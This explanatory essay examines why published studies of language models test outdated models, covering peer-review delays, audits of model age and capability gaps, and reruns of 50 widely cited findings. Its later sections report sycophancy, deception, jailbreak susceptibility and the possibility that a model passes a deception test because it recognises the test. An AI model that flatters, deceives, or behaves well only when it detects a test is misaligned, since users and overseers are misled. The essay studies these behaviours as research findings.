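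The main conclusion held, and the new evidence was better, though the revised paper narrowed the claim a little by adding that it applied to "particular tasks". But the models and the graders had changed together. For the part of the test that OpenAI had built, a panel of the three new models now graded the answers instead of GPT-4.1 alone. The Claude model also changed from Sonnet to Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. A reader comparing the two drafts could not tell which change had moved a score. In the second round, one referee asked the authors to address the change of versions, which the revision had introduced.

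### An illustration of the revision loop

Suppose three developers each release a model every four months on average, at random times that do not depend on one another. Together they release 0.75 models a month, so a three-month revision round sees 2.25 releases on average. The chance of a round with no release at all is

P(no release) = e^(−0.75 × months)

which for three months is about 10%.

Now suppose a referee approves a paper only if no new model comes out during a round of review. The authors test every current model at the start of each round, and start again if another is released before the round ends. The average wait for approval is then the length of a round divided by the chance that no model is released during it.

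| Length of round | Average number of releases | Chance of no release | Average wait under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.75 | 47% | 2 months |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 22% | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2.25 | 10.5% | 28 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 1.1% | 45 years |

No journal is known to apply such a rule, and the numbers depend on the assumptions behind them. Real releases tend to cluster because developers respond to each other, which makes quiet periods more likely than the table suggests. Many releases are also too minor to matter to a given study. Still, the wait grows much faster than the length of the round. A team that needs a month to run its tests might catch up, but one that needs six months, perhaps because it has to recruit doctors, is very unlikely to.

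Production time has the same effect. On these assumptions, a paper updated on the day of acceptance that then waited 64 days for publication, as Humanity's Last Exam did, would have about a 21% chance of appearing before the next model release.

### OpenScholar: a newer figure outside the paper

OpenScholar is a system that answers scientific questions by finding passages in 45 million open-access papers and writing an answer that cites them. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory in Seattle, built it with several other institutions. Asai (2024), in *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models*, announced it on 19 November 2024. The accompanying preprint reported that GPT-4o, asked to cite recent literature, fabricated 78 to 90% of its citations. (The abstract attributes this figure to GPT-4o and the introduction to GPT-4,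 another case of names causing confusion.)

Nature published the paper in early February 2026, more than fourteen months later, when GPT-4o was nearly 21 months old. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), still used the 78 to 90% figure as its first example.

Before then, Akari Asai, the paper's lead author, had tested GPT-5 for a Nature news article, which the website Human Progress quotes. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong, about half GPT-4o's rate. With web access, it scored 55% for correctness on a set of computer science questions, compared with 54% for human experts and 57% for a version of OpenScholar.

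The offline figure supports the paper's warning, since a model that gets two citations in five wrong is still not a safe guide to the literature. But the press release compares OpenScholar, which searches for papers, with a model answering from memory, and once GPT-5 could search as well, OpenScholar's lead shrank to two points. The small open model that the press release describes may not have even that lead. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version built on GPT-4o, and its summary chart appears to give that version 57% and the small model 51%. If the news article used the GPT-4o version, GPT-5 with web access had already overtaken the small model.

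Adding GPT-5's automatic scores to the paper would probably have taken little work, since Asai had already run the test. Repeating the human comparison would have taken more. Sixteen scientists had judged the systems' answers against 108 answers written by experts, each of which took about an hour to write. The expert answers could be reused, but someone would have had to read and judge all of the new model's answers.

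Updating the comparison with GPT-5 might not have satisfied critics for long either. In May 2026, Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, complained that the benchmarking predated current frontier models. His *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the untested systems. His criticism of the comparison is fair, because a lead over GPT-4o is weak evidence of a lead over these newer models. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) described later systems that grew out of OpenScholar, so the paper compared an old model with an old version of the tool.

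### The Stroop test: newer models that readers missed

In the Stroop test, people see colour names printed in ink of other colours and have to name the ink. Someone who sees "red" in blue ink must say "blue" and suppress the urge to read the word. Psychologists use the test to measure control over attention. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave it to language models and posted the results in March 2025 as a preprint, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*. Transformers are the type of network these models use.

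The study appeared in 2026 in PNAS Nexus, a sister journal of PNAS. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in mismatched lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, scoring 76% on lists of twenty, but fell to 24% on lists of forty. People stay around 95% accurate even in very long tests.

The study's authors had tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, as TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* explains, but readers on Reddit still attacked the study for using outdated models. Many of these critics may not have seen the newer tests, which TechRadar describes as "somewhat buried" in the paper. TechRadar also notes that the authors still called the older models state of the art at one point.

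The authors tested the newer models on a smaller sample and reported only "slight" improvements. A few dozen answers would be enough to show a fall in accuracy like GPT-4o's, from 91% to 15%, but distinguishing 20% accuracy from 25% takes roughly a thousand answers from each model, by a standard calculation. The added tests can therefore support the claim that newer models still fail on long lists, but they are a poor basis for saying how much those models have improved. PNAS Nexus' news release, *AI fails classic attention test*, says only that the newer models gave similar results and doesn't mention the smaller sample.

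The authors also note that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run code that solves the test perfectly. They treat this as a way around the weakness, which is reasonable if the question is how the network handles conflicting information, but less convincing if the question is whether the product can do the task. Testing more transformers also can't settle whether the authors are right that the weakness is inherent in the architecture. Every model they added is a transformer, so another failure could be due to the architecture or to too little training on the task.

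### When the additions are only partial

Authors under time pressure tend to give the new models a shorter test than the old ones, as in the Stroop study. This is often better than adding nothing, but the two sets of results may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The Nature Medicine study may have a related problem. Its methods section gives February 2026 as the access date for the general-purpose models, but lists both autumn 2025 and February 2026 for each clinical tool. If the clinical tools' answers to the 1,000 public questions date from autumn, the revised paper compares new general-purpose models with older versions of the clinical tools. The doctors' ratings seem less likely to have this problem, because the researchers created that test during the revision.

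Testing newer models on public questions can also make them look better than they are. One of the Nature Medicine referees observed that such tests partly measure how new a model is, since later models have had more opportunity to train on the questions. The private clinical questions addressed this problem well, but few teams have access to a hospital's records.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. Suppose a team tries five new models, finds that three support its conclusion, and reports only those three. Every number in the table would be correct, but readers would be misled. Nobody has shown that the teams described here did this. A published peer review file helps only partly, because it shows what referees requested and what authors sent back, but not any tests the authors ran and never mentioned. A list of every model tried, with dates, would help more.

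Many readers never get past the abstract. If new results appear only in a late section or a supplement, journalists will keep quoting the old ones, and critics will keep complaining that nobody ran the new tests. Humanity's Last Exam reworded a claim after adding GPT-5, but the Stroop paper kept the phrase "state of the art" for models that were a generation older than the ones in its own additional tests.

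### A rule against asking for closed models

ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, discourages some of these requests. Under its guidance, referees can reasonably ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the authors' claim. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on the study of closed models.

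The guidance gives two main reasons. Outsiders know too little about closed models, including whether the test questions were in their training data, so the comparison may mean very little. Reviewers who ask for it also often assume that only the "best" models are worth studying, although many questions need more openness than those models offer. For instance, a researcher who wants to know how training data shapes a model's behaviour learns little from a model whose training data are secret. Under a broader rule in the same guidance, authors need only enough evidence for the claim they make, and reviewers may suggest further experiments but should not reject a paper for lacking them.

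The case against the rule is that most people use closed models. A paper that warns doctors about AI advice but tests only small open models leaves out the systems that doctors are likely to consult. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a closed model is also sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that something is possible. For example, one closed model that does a task disproves the claim that no language model can do it, even if the developer keeps details of the model secret.

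The exception in the guidance covers most such cases, because a claim about language models in general also concerns closed ones. Under the guidance, referees should also object when authors test models of a certain size and then draw conclusions about all models. Authors can respond by adding models or narrowing the claim, and narrowing it takes an afternoon. Strachan and colleagues, for example, could have narrowed theirs by keeping "GPT Models" in their title.

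ACL Rolling Review also limits what referees can newly require during revision. Authors who resubmit have to compare their work only with closely related research published at least three months before their original submission. Returning referees should not raise new issues unless the revision itself has produced contradictory or questionable results. The cut-off applies to related research and does not mention new models, but a journal could extend it to them so that authors would not have to keep adding newer models with each revision. Some claims about whole classes of models would then reach print after a newer model had already contradicted them. Under such a rule, Humanity's Last Exam could have left out GPT-5, and its claim that all models are poorly calibrated might have stayed in the paper.

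## How far behind the newest models is published research, and is review to blame?

Three audits from 2026 found that studies of language models commonly test models well behind the newest ones, and the two larger audits found that the gap is growing. Slow publication explains part of the gap, and probably most of it for some journal articles. But faster review would not change the fact that many researchers start with a model that is already behind.

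### The capability gap

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the capability gap between the model a study tested and the best model then available, using the difference in their scores on a general capability index. The two Harvard researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They could calculate the gap for 12,668 of these.

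The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the index and sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When a paper tested several models, Gringras and Salahshoor counted the highest-scoring one.

In the September 2026 version of the paper, the median gap on the day of testing is 10.45 points. That is about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out just under fourteen months apart. It is slightly less than the 12.63 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and slightly less than one model generation, which averaged 12.29 points across the four pairs the researchers compared, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap corresponds to ten months of progress.

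This doesn't mean that the typical model was ten months old, because a developer can release a small, cheap model today that scores ten points below the best one. The gap also doesn't show how much a study's result would change on a better model, as Gringras and Salahshoor point out. Ten points may turn failure into success on one task and make no difference on another.

About one in six papers tested the best model available, while a quarter tested models more than 16.72 points behind it. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education.

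The gap widened by an average of 4.07 points a year, because the models in published studies improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best models. The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 in 2024, then rose to 14.01 for papers from 2025 and early 2026. GPT-4 probably explains the dip, because it stayed close to the top for about a year after its release in March 2023 and was the most common model in papers published in 2024. Developers then released much stronger models, but researchers still used GPT-4 and GPT-4o most often.

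The size of the gap depends heavily on which model "ChatGPT" is taken to mean. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model appears only under that name, and Gringras and Salahshoor count it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If they instead assume that researchers used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap falls from 10.45 to 2.21 points. Excluding these papers gives a median of 7.49. They also checked 189 of these papers whose full text identified the model. The assumed model was weaker than the real one in 119 and never stronger. Correcting the 189 papers did not change the overall median, but they are only a tenth of the 1,897, so 10.45 is probably too high.

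Other choices matter less or raise the figure. Two human coders agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. Using each paper's furthest-behind model instead of its best one raises the median to 14.01. The gap also grows over time on two other capability indexes. The keyword search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers, but a sample of the missed papers was no closer to the frontier.

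### What the abstracts claim

A large gap does less harm if authors name the model they tested and limit their conclusions to it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead make claims about a whole class of models. The language model that classified the abstracts caught only about three in four such claims, so the researchers corrected its count using 231 papers that two people had also classified. The share in those papers was 53.2%. The two people sometimes disagreed, and correcting the count with only one person's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose were used.

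Class-level claims are also becoming more common. The odds that an abstract makes one rose by about 23% with each year of publication. The share also rose in most of the human-coded papers, from 42.4% of those published between 2022 and 2024 to 59.9% of those published in 2025 and 2026. An important weakness of the count is that it treats a conclusion drawn from twenty strong models, which may be quite reasonable, the same as one drawn from a single weak model.

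Readers often can't tell what the researchers tested, even from the full text. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, which makes them work in steps and can change their results considerably. Among papers that tested such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether the mode was on.

Gringras and Salahshoor found three problems together in 8.9% of the papers where they expected a comparison with people: the tested model was at least 12 points behind, the setup was minimal or poorly described, and the abstract made a class-level claim without any human comparison. The figure is 36.8% if either a class-level claim or a missing human comparison is enough for the third problem.

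### Model age in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured time rather than capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. They searched titles and abstracts for model names using fixed text patterns, and could date a model in 5,775 of them.

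On Bin Tareaf and colleagues' measure, the average age of the newest model at publication rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. Some increase was inevitable, because a model family with no new releases gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept to the mix of models they used in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compare the two rates of increase and calculate that the move to newer models offset 56% of this ageing.

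The lag differed greatly by type of study. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Trials were also furthest behind among empirical studies when the researchers counted model generations instead of quarters, at 2.81 generations compared with 1.73 for preprints. But the sample contained only 84 randomised trials, and only 58 of those named a model that the researchers could date. In the middle half of those 58, the models were 6 to 30 months old. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference for trials was no longer significant under one of their two statistical methods.

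The overall average from Bin Tareaf and colleagues also includes reviews and commentaries, which may mention an old model without testing anything. Their table of model releases ends in late 2025, so families with newer releases look older than they should in the last two quarters. The researchers call this table the part of their study most open to challenge and published it in full so that others can correct it.

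### Forty records, one by one

Carlo Iacono, of Charles Sturt University in Australia, used a much smaller sample for *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) and published the details of every record. The 40 studies appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and Iacono chose them to cover a wide range of tasks and types of publication.

The newest model in each paper had a median age at publication of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. (The remaining record was a laboratory report.) Two of Nature's four language model papers from 2024 were close to this journal median, at fourteen months. The oldest model was in a study of how GPT-4 ranked students' answers. Its main tests took place in 2023, but it was published in October 2025, when GPT-4 was 939 days old.

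Thirty-five of the 40 studies included at least one superseded model, and only seven identified a model precisely enough to fix the build. Three clearly included a refresh:

- A team testing ChatGPT's advice on status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure, added GPT-5 and published three weeks after its release.
- A comparison of successive GPT models on medical cases extended its tests to GPT-5.
- The developers of DevBench, a coding benchmark, updated their preprint with models as little as 22 days old.

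In a fourth study, on predicting people's social decisions, the authors ran a late check on GPT-4o but did not present it as an update.

Even preprints can test old models. Three that appeared on the same day in July 2026 tested models between 455 and 722 days old. The one with the oldest model was also a conference paper, so peer review may account for some of the 722 days.

Iacono chose and coded the records alone, though GPT-5.6 helped him find candidates and draft the paper. He does not treat the results as estimates for the whole field. His figures for the models' ages are also approximate when a study gives only a name such as GPT-4o.

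### How much of the gap builds up after testing?

Gringras and Salahshoor set out to measure how far the tested models were behind the newest ones on the day of testing, before a journal had received the paper. If they knew every test date, time under review could explain almost none of that gap. But only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, ranging from 28% in medicine to 5% in coding. For papers without one, they assume that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

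The 180-day figure was chosen because it is close to the median time from submission to publication. It therefore leaves out the time spent on writing and on any earlier rejections.

The researchers also tried other assumptions. Assuming no delay gives a gap of 14.84 points, which is roughly the gap on the day of publication. Comparing this with the other results shows how much of the gap would have built up after testing.

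| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap at testing | Built up after testing | Share of the gap at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 points | – | – |
| 90 days | 12.63 points | 2.21 points | 15% |
| 180 days | 10.45 points | 4.39 points | 30% |
| 270 days | 7.74 points | 7.10 points | 48% |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 11.01 points | 74% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the medians and are only approximate, since medians do not subtract exactly.)

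No single assumed publication delay is right for every paper. A delay of 180 days is too short for many articles in journals such as Nature and too long for most preprints. Using 180 days for both, Gringras and Salahshoor report a median gap of 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for preprints. This assumption probably makes the journal figure too high and the preprint figure too low, so part of the difference is publication delay that should have been excluded. The two groups also cover different fields, which may account for some of the rest.

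The median gap was smaller, at 3.52 points, in the 746 papers that gave a test date and had a usable score. One explanation is that the wait is much longer than 180 days for most papers, which would make the true gap at testing much smaller than 10.45 points. Another is that these papers are unusual, since authors who record their test dates may be more careful to choose a recent model. Applying the 180-day assumption to the same 746 papers would help to settle this. The assumption would be the main problem if their median rose to about 10 points, while a median still near 3.52 would mean that these papers are different from the rest.

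An earlier version of the audit, dated April 2026, included an exploratory estimate that about a quarter of the gap fell within the delay expected from peer review. In the September version, Gringras and Salahshoor no longer draw that conclusion, and state that outside figures on publication delay cannot by themselves show how much of the gap the delay causes. The change seems justified, because the answer depends strongly on test dates, which most papers do not give.

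#### Six articles with known test dates

Iacono's records allow a more direct check. In six of his journal articles, all testing took place within a single month, so the newest model's age can be split into the time before the test and the time after it. When no exact day is given, the split uses the middle of the month.

| Subject of the article | Newest model | Age at testing | Test to publication | Share after testing |
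|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian internal medicine exams | GPT-5 | 39 days | 79 days | 67% |
| Persian surgery exams | GPT-5 | 39 days | 235 days | 86% |
| Creativity tests | DeepSeek-V3 | 51 days | 249 days | 83% |
| Diabetes advice | GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 40 days | 439 days | 92% |
| How GPT-4o describes science | GPT-4o | 165 days | 474 days | 74% |
| Tools for detecting AI text | GPT-4o | 367 days | 410 days | 53% |

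In all six studies, most of the age built up after testing, although only just in the last one. The two exam studies offer the clearest comparison because they had the same lead author, tested the same three models in September 2025 and appeared in the same journal, Scientific Reports. One came out in December and the other the following May, so the 156-day difference arose entirely after testing.

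Six articles are too few to represent the whole literature, and review takes up only part of the time between testing and publication. For Humanity's Last Exam, review took about 55% of the time between the first tests and publication. If that proportion were typical, the shares in the earlier table would mean that review accounts for roughly 8% to 41% of the gap at publication. That range includes the abandoned estimate of a quarter but is too wide to support it.

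### Do randomised trials choose older models?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that randomised trials in medical research test old models mainly because researchers choose old ones, not because trials take a long time.

Their argument depends on separating actively developed model families, which had a release in 2024 or later, from discontinued ones, which did not. Of the 58 trials with a datable model, 62% had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The models in the other 22 trials were almost exactly as old as those in other types of study, with an estimated difference of 0.02 quarters, plus or minus about half a quarter. If slow research were the reason trials tested older models, one would expect these 22 trials to have tested older models too.

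But this does not follow, because the researchers date each model family a study names from the latest release available when the study appeared, even if the study tested an older version. Their example is a randomised trial from spring 2026 that names GPT-4. They count the model as four quarters old because their table treats GPT-4.1, from spring 2025, as the latest GPT-4 release. If the trial used the original GPT-4, the model was thirteen quarters old.

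The rule hides the delay that the comparison needs to detect, because it dates a trial's model from the newest release in its family, even if that release came out while the trial was under way. The longer a trial takes, the more such releases there can be. A trial that took three years and a preprint that took three weeks get the same model age if they name the same families and appear in the same quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose this rule to avoid exaggerating the age of models, which is sensible for measuring the overall trend. When they dated every family from its first release instead, the average age rose about twice as fast.

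The division into active and discontinued families causes a similar problem. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and an obvious choice for a trial. The audit's release table lists nothing newer in that family, so a trial published two years later would count as a study of a discontinued model, even though the model was in wide use when the trial began. A study that takes longer is more likely to have started when fewer of today's families existed, so the label partly reflects how long the study took. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the label cannot bias the comparison because it describes the family and not the study.

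The text patterns also distort the results by counting "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, whichever model it was running. As printed in the supplement, they count even "ChatGPT-4o" as GPT-3.5, because the pattern for GPT-4 works only when "GPT" begins a word. A 2025 trial of GPT-4o could therefore count as a trial of a model from early 2023. This may affect trials more than other studies, since only half of the trials that named a model specified its version, versus 83% of studies that compared models.

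Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that 22 trials cannot rule out some effect of research time. These problems with dating matter more than the small number of trials, because even many more trials dated in this way could not show an effect.

Researchers' choice of models may still explain part of the lag. Observational studies named models about as recent as those in most other empirical work, which suggests that research on patients does not have to use old models. However, some of these studies analyse existing records and can be quick. A better test would compare the model in each trial with those available when the trial began. Trial registries usually record that date, so researchers could check whether the model was already outdated at the start or became outdated later.

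### Cost, access and cheaper models

Some of the gap clearly exists before testing begins. The median gap for papers published in 2023 was 12.63 points, exactly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For most of that year, ChatGPT users could use GPT-3.5 for free but generally had to pay for GPT-4, so researchers who tested the free version were already a model generation behind when they started.

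The gap's fall to 2.21 points in 2024 also suggests that review is not the main cause of its changes from year to year, because journals did not become much faster that year and then much slower again. The gap seems to have depended more on how quickly developers improved their best models and how soon researchers began to use them.

Gringras and Salahshoor also found 4,014 papers that tested a model when its developer already offered a stronger one in the same family, released within 90 days of it. These were about a third of the papers with a known gap, or about a fifth if papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version are excluded. Publication delay cannot explain the choice of model in these papers, because a better one of about the same age was already available.

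How much capability they gave up is less certain. The median shortfall was 12.63 points, but 2,588 of the 4,014 cases involved one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That pair qualified only because the index lists their releases as exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, reduces the median to 8.54 points. On another capability index, the median shortfall is zero.

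Price is an obvious reason to choose a weaker model. In their April version, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that a frontier reasoning model could cost 10 to 100 times as much per unit of text as a cheaper model from the same developer, so a test that costs $50 on the cheaper model would cost $500 to $5,000 on the stronger one. That could rule out a student project, but it would usually be a small part of the budget for a trial that recruits patients. Cost therefore explains the use of weak models in quick evaluations better than in randomised trials.

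In hospitals and schools, access may matter more than price. A hospital may allow patient data only on systems it has approved, and a teaching tool keeps the model it was built on until someone replaces it. Iacono's records include a study of students' views of a university chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, which was 758 days old when the article appeared. The researchers used GPT-5 to polish their text, but studying a newer model could not have shown what students thought of the chatbot they had used.

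Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to examine the role of price directly by comparing each tested model with the best one that cost no more than ten times as much as the cheapest basic model on the same date. If the gap had nearly disappeared, cost would have been a likely explanation for much of it. They did not run the analysis because it required every model's price on every test date from 2022 to 2026, and they had recorded prices only for April 2026.

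## Which findings still hold when the models change?

A study can lag far behind the newest models and still be correct. Iacono illustrates this by reporting one score in two ways. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" specifies the model and the date, so it stays true whatever OpenAI releases next. "Large language models achieve 68%" describes a group of models that changes every few months, so it can become false even if nobody made a mistake in the experiment.

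Few readers care about a single model snapshot for its own sake, so researchers usually draw a present-tense conclusion from it. How long that conclusion stays true depends on what it is about.

### Five kinds of claim

Iacono sorts claims into four kinds by how sensitive they are to new models: claims about current capability, the behaviour of deployed systems, patterns of error and their mechanisms, and effects on people and institutions. Existence claims, which state that some model can do something, are a useful fifth kind. Iacono's scheme is only a proposal, and he has not tested whether different reviewers would sort the same claims the same way.

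Claims about current capability, such as scores, rankings and statements about what AI can or can't do, usually go out of date fastest because developers set out to improve these results. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, though the test setup also changed. Even the small step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 brought reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four other tests.

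Rankings of models go out of date just as easily. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* (2026), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter discusses a study in which people used a model to identify a medical condition relevant to a scenario. They succeeded 42 to 54% of the time with GPT-4o and 34 to 40% with Cohere's Command R+. Reiter points out that the newer GPT-5.4 may not have the same advantage over Cohere's newer Command A. He also warns against assuming, without testing it, that GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-4o on this task.

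The behaviour of a deployed system, such as what it refuses or how much it costs, can change without a new model name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou repeatedly asked GPT-4 whether a number was prime. Its success rate fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers*. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they had found no evidence of lost capability. They said GPT-4 had started responding differently to certain prompts, and users needed slightly different wording to get the same performance. By June, the March figure no longer described how the product answered that prompt, but neither figure reliably measured what the model could do.

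An error pattern can persist after a paper's scores are out of date if newer models share its cause. Developers still train language models to predict text, so a weakness that comes from text prediction may shrink with each release but remain recognisable. If the cause is a gap in one developer's training data, the weakness may be gone in the next version. Iacono suggests retesting a few representative failures and stating which mechanism should carry over to other models.

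Findings about people and institutions tend to go out of date slowly, because students, doctors and hospitals change their habits less often than developers change their models. A study of how clinicians fit an AI tool into their working day may still be useful after the hospital has replaced the tool. But such findings still depend partly on the model, since students' trust in a chatbot that often makes mistakes may be a poor guide to their trust in one that rarely does.

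A finding that a model can do something stays true when new models are released, because one success is enough to prove it. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified showed that a language model can fix about three-quarters of the bugs in that test, and this will remain true after OpenAI withdraws GPT-5. Likewise, one documented deception proves that a model can deceive a user under certain conditions, but it is not evidence of how often that happens or whether current models do it. A finding that no model can do something is far more likely to go out of date, because a single new model can disprove it.

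### Fifty findings, twenty newer models

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers. Both researchers are at Stanford, and one had worked on the prime-number study. The original papers date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider. The 20 models came out between July 2024 and September 2026 and include large and small ones, some with public weights and some closed.

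For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on their panel of models and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

relative effect size = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

An effect that has kept its original strength scores 1, and one that has vanished scores 0. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if the value is 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper reported that a model invented 55% of its references, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 11%.

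| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; overlooking facts in the middle of long texts; inventing references; abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but failing to infer that B is A; preferring longer answers when judging; inventing names of software packages; giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training |
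| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own answers when judging; giving praise that follows the user's preference; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

These results fit Iacono's scheme fairly well. Most of the expired findings were failures of capability, while most of those that persisted or strengthened concerned preferences and judgement. There were exceptions. Models used to leak private details when summarising meetings and to leave more questions unanswered in Arabic than in English, and both effects expired. The preference for AI-written abstracts even reversed in the fitted trend.

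Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Three of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters (30%) persisted or strengthened, compared with 22% of all 50 findings. In groups this small, one or two different verdicts could remove that difference.

One finding that no longer holds is that language models often invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews. They searched for the works it cited and found that 55% did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references.

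The 55% figure is therefore badly out of date as a fact about AI in general. But some recent models still invent references, which is compatible with an expired verdict because the verdict depends on the trend across the whole panel. The finding about hallucination in specialised subjects has only weakened. Researchers who ask for sources on an obscure topic, or who use one of the weaker models, still have good reason to check them.

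### Sycophancy and deception

Queen and Zou's results show that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, includes behaviours that have changed in opposite directions. Older models often abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, but that finding no longer holds. The tendency to adjust praise to the user's preference, however, has become stronger. Models give a user's poem warmer comments when the user says they love it than when they say they dislike it, and this difference may now be larger than the original study found.

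A likely reason is that developers can check factual answers and reward a model for keeping to the correct one. They can't check the quality of a poem in the same way, so training relies more on what people like to hear. Gubailovsky recounts that when OpenAI went back to an earlier build of GPT-4o in April 2025, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings. The model had learned to please people instead of helping them. This explanation would also fit the other preferences that survived in the study, but Queen and Zou's reruns measure only how effects changed, which isn't enough to establish why.

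The six expired findings are weak support for the class-level claim that models no longer flatter or deceive, because the other five of the eleven findings in this group did not expire. The one-fifth threshold is also lenient for behaviour that can do serious harm. A finding that an early model misled users in half of a study's test conversations counts as expired even if newer models still do so in a tenth of them.

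Deception is also harder to retest than letter counting. If a newer model passes an old test of deception, it may have become more honest, or its training data may have included the published scenario. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test could still deceive users in a situation nobody has written about. Testing it on new scenarios with the same structure would help to separate these explanations.

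### How much weight can the verdicts bear?

Widely cited findings are not typical. Researchers like to cite striking failures, and developers hear about those failures and can train against them. For example, models' miscounting of the letters in "strawberry" became a popular joke, which gave every developer a reason to fix it. An obscure weakness may last longer because nobody is working on it. Striking results also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the experiment, because they are sometimes partly due to luck. Queen and Zou ran reproduction checks, which should limit this problem.

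Almost all the findings the researchers list are about weaknesses. A list that included achievements would probably have had more findings that still hold, for the same reason that existence claims last. The researchers also did not look for new weaknesses that appeared in the meantime. Their figures therefore show that many of the old weaknesses have faded, but not that newer models have fewer weaknesses overall.

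When a finding goes out of date also depends on which model was originally tested. Walters and Wilder also tested GPT-4, which invented 18% of its references. With GPT-4 as the baseline instead of GPT-3.5, the finding would be out of date once newer models' rate of invented references fell to 3.6%, rather than 11%.

The trend lines add further uncertainty. Suppose a straight line gives a relative effect size of 0.6 for models released in July 2024 and 0.1 for those released 26 months later, in September 2026. It crosses 0.2 after about 21 months, in spring 2026. If the final value were 0.15, the line would cross two months later, and if it were 0.21, the finding would not have expired. With only 20 models, a few unusual ones could shift the final value that much. The mix of models also matters, because a panel with more small models among its early releases would show improvement even if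 models of each size had stayed the same.

Dates before July 2024 are especially uncertain. Some of the original papers came out in 2022 and 2023, but the panel contains no models from those years. The reruns can show that an effect had expired by July 2024, but estimating the exact month requires extrapolating beyond the data.

Using the original prompts makes the comparison fair in one sense, since only the model changes. But Narayanan and Kapoor list three difficulties in testing language models that apply to reruns as well:

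- The result may depend on the wording of the prompt.
- The test may not measure what its name suggests.
- The questions may be in the training data.

A prompt that exposed a weakness in GPT-3.5 may be too easy for a model from 2026, even if the weakness would reappear on a harder task.

### Does a finding outlast its review?

Queen and Zou write that most of the findings had stopped holding or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. According to Gubailovsky, those that expired lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, whereas the stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

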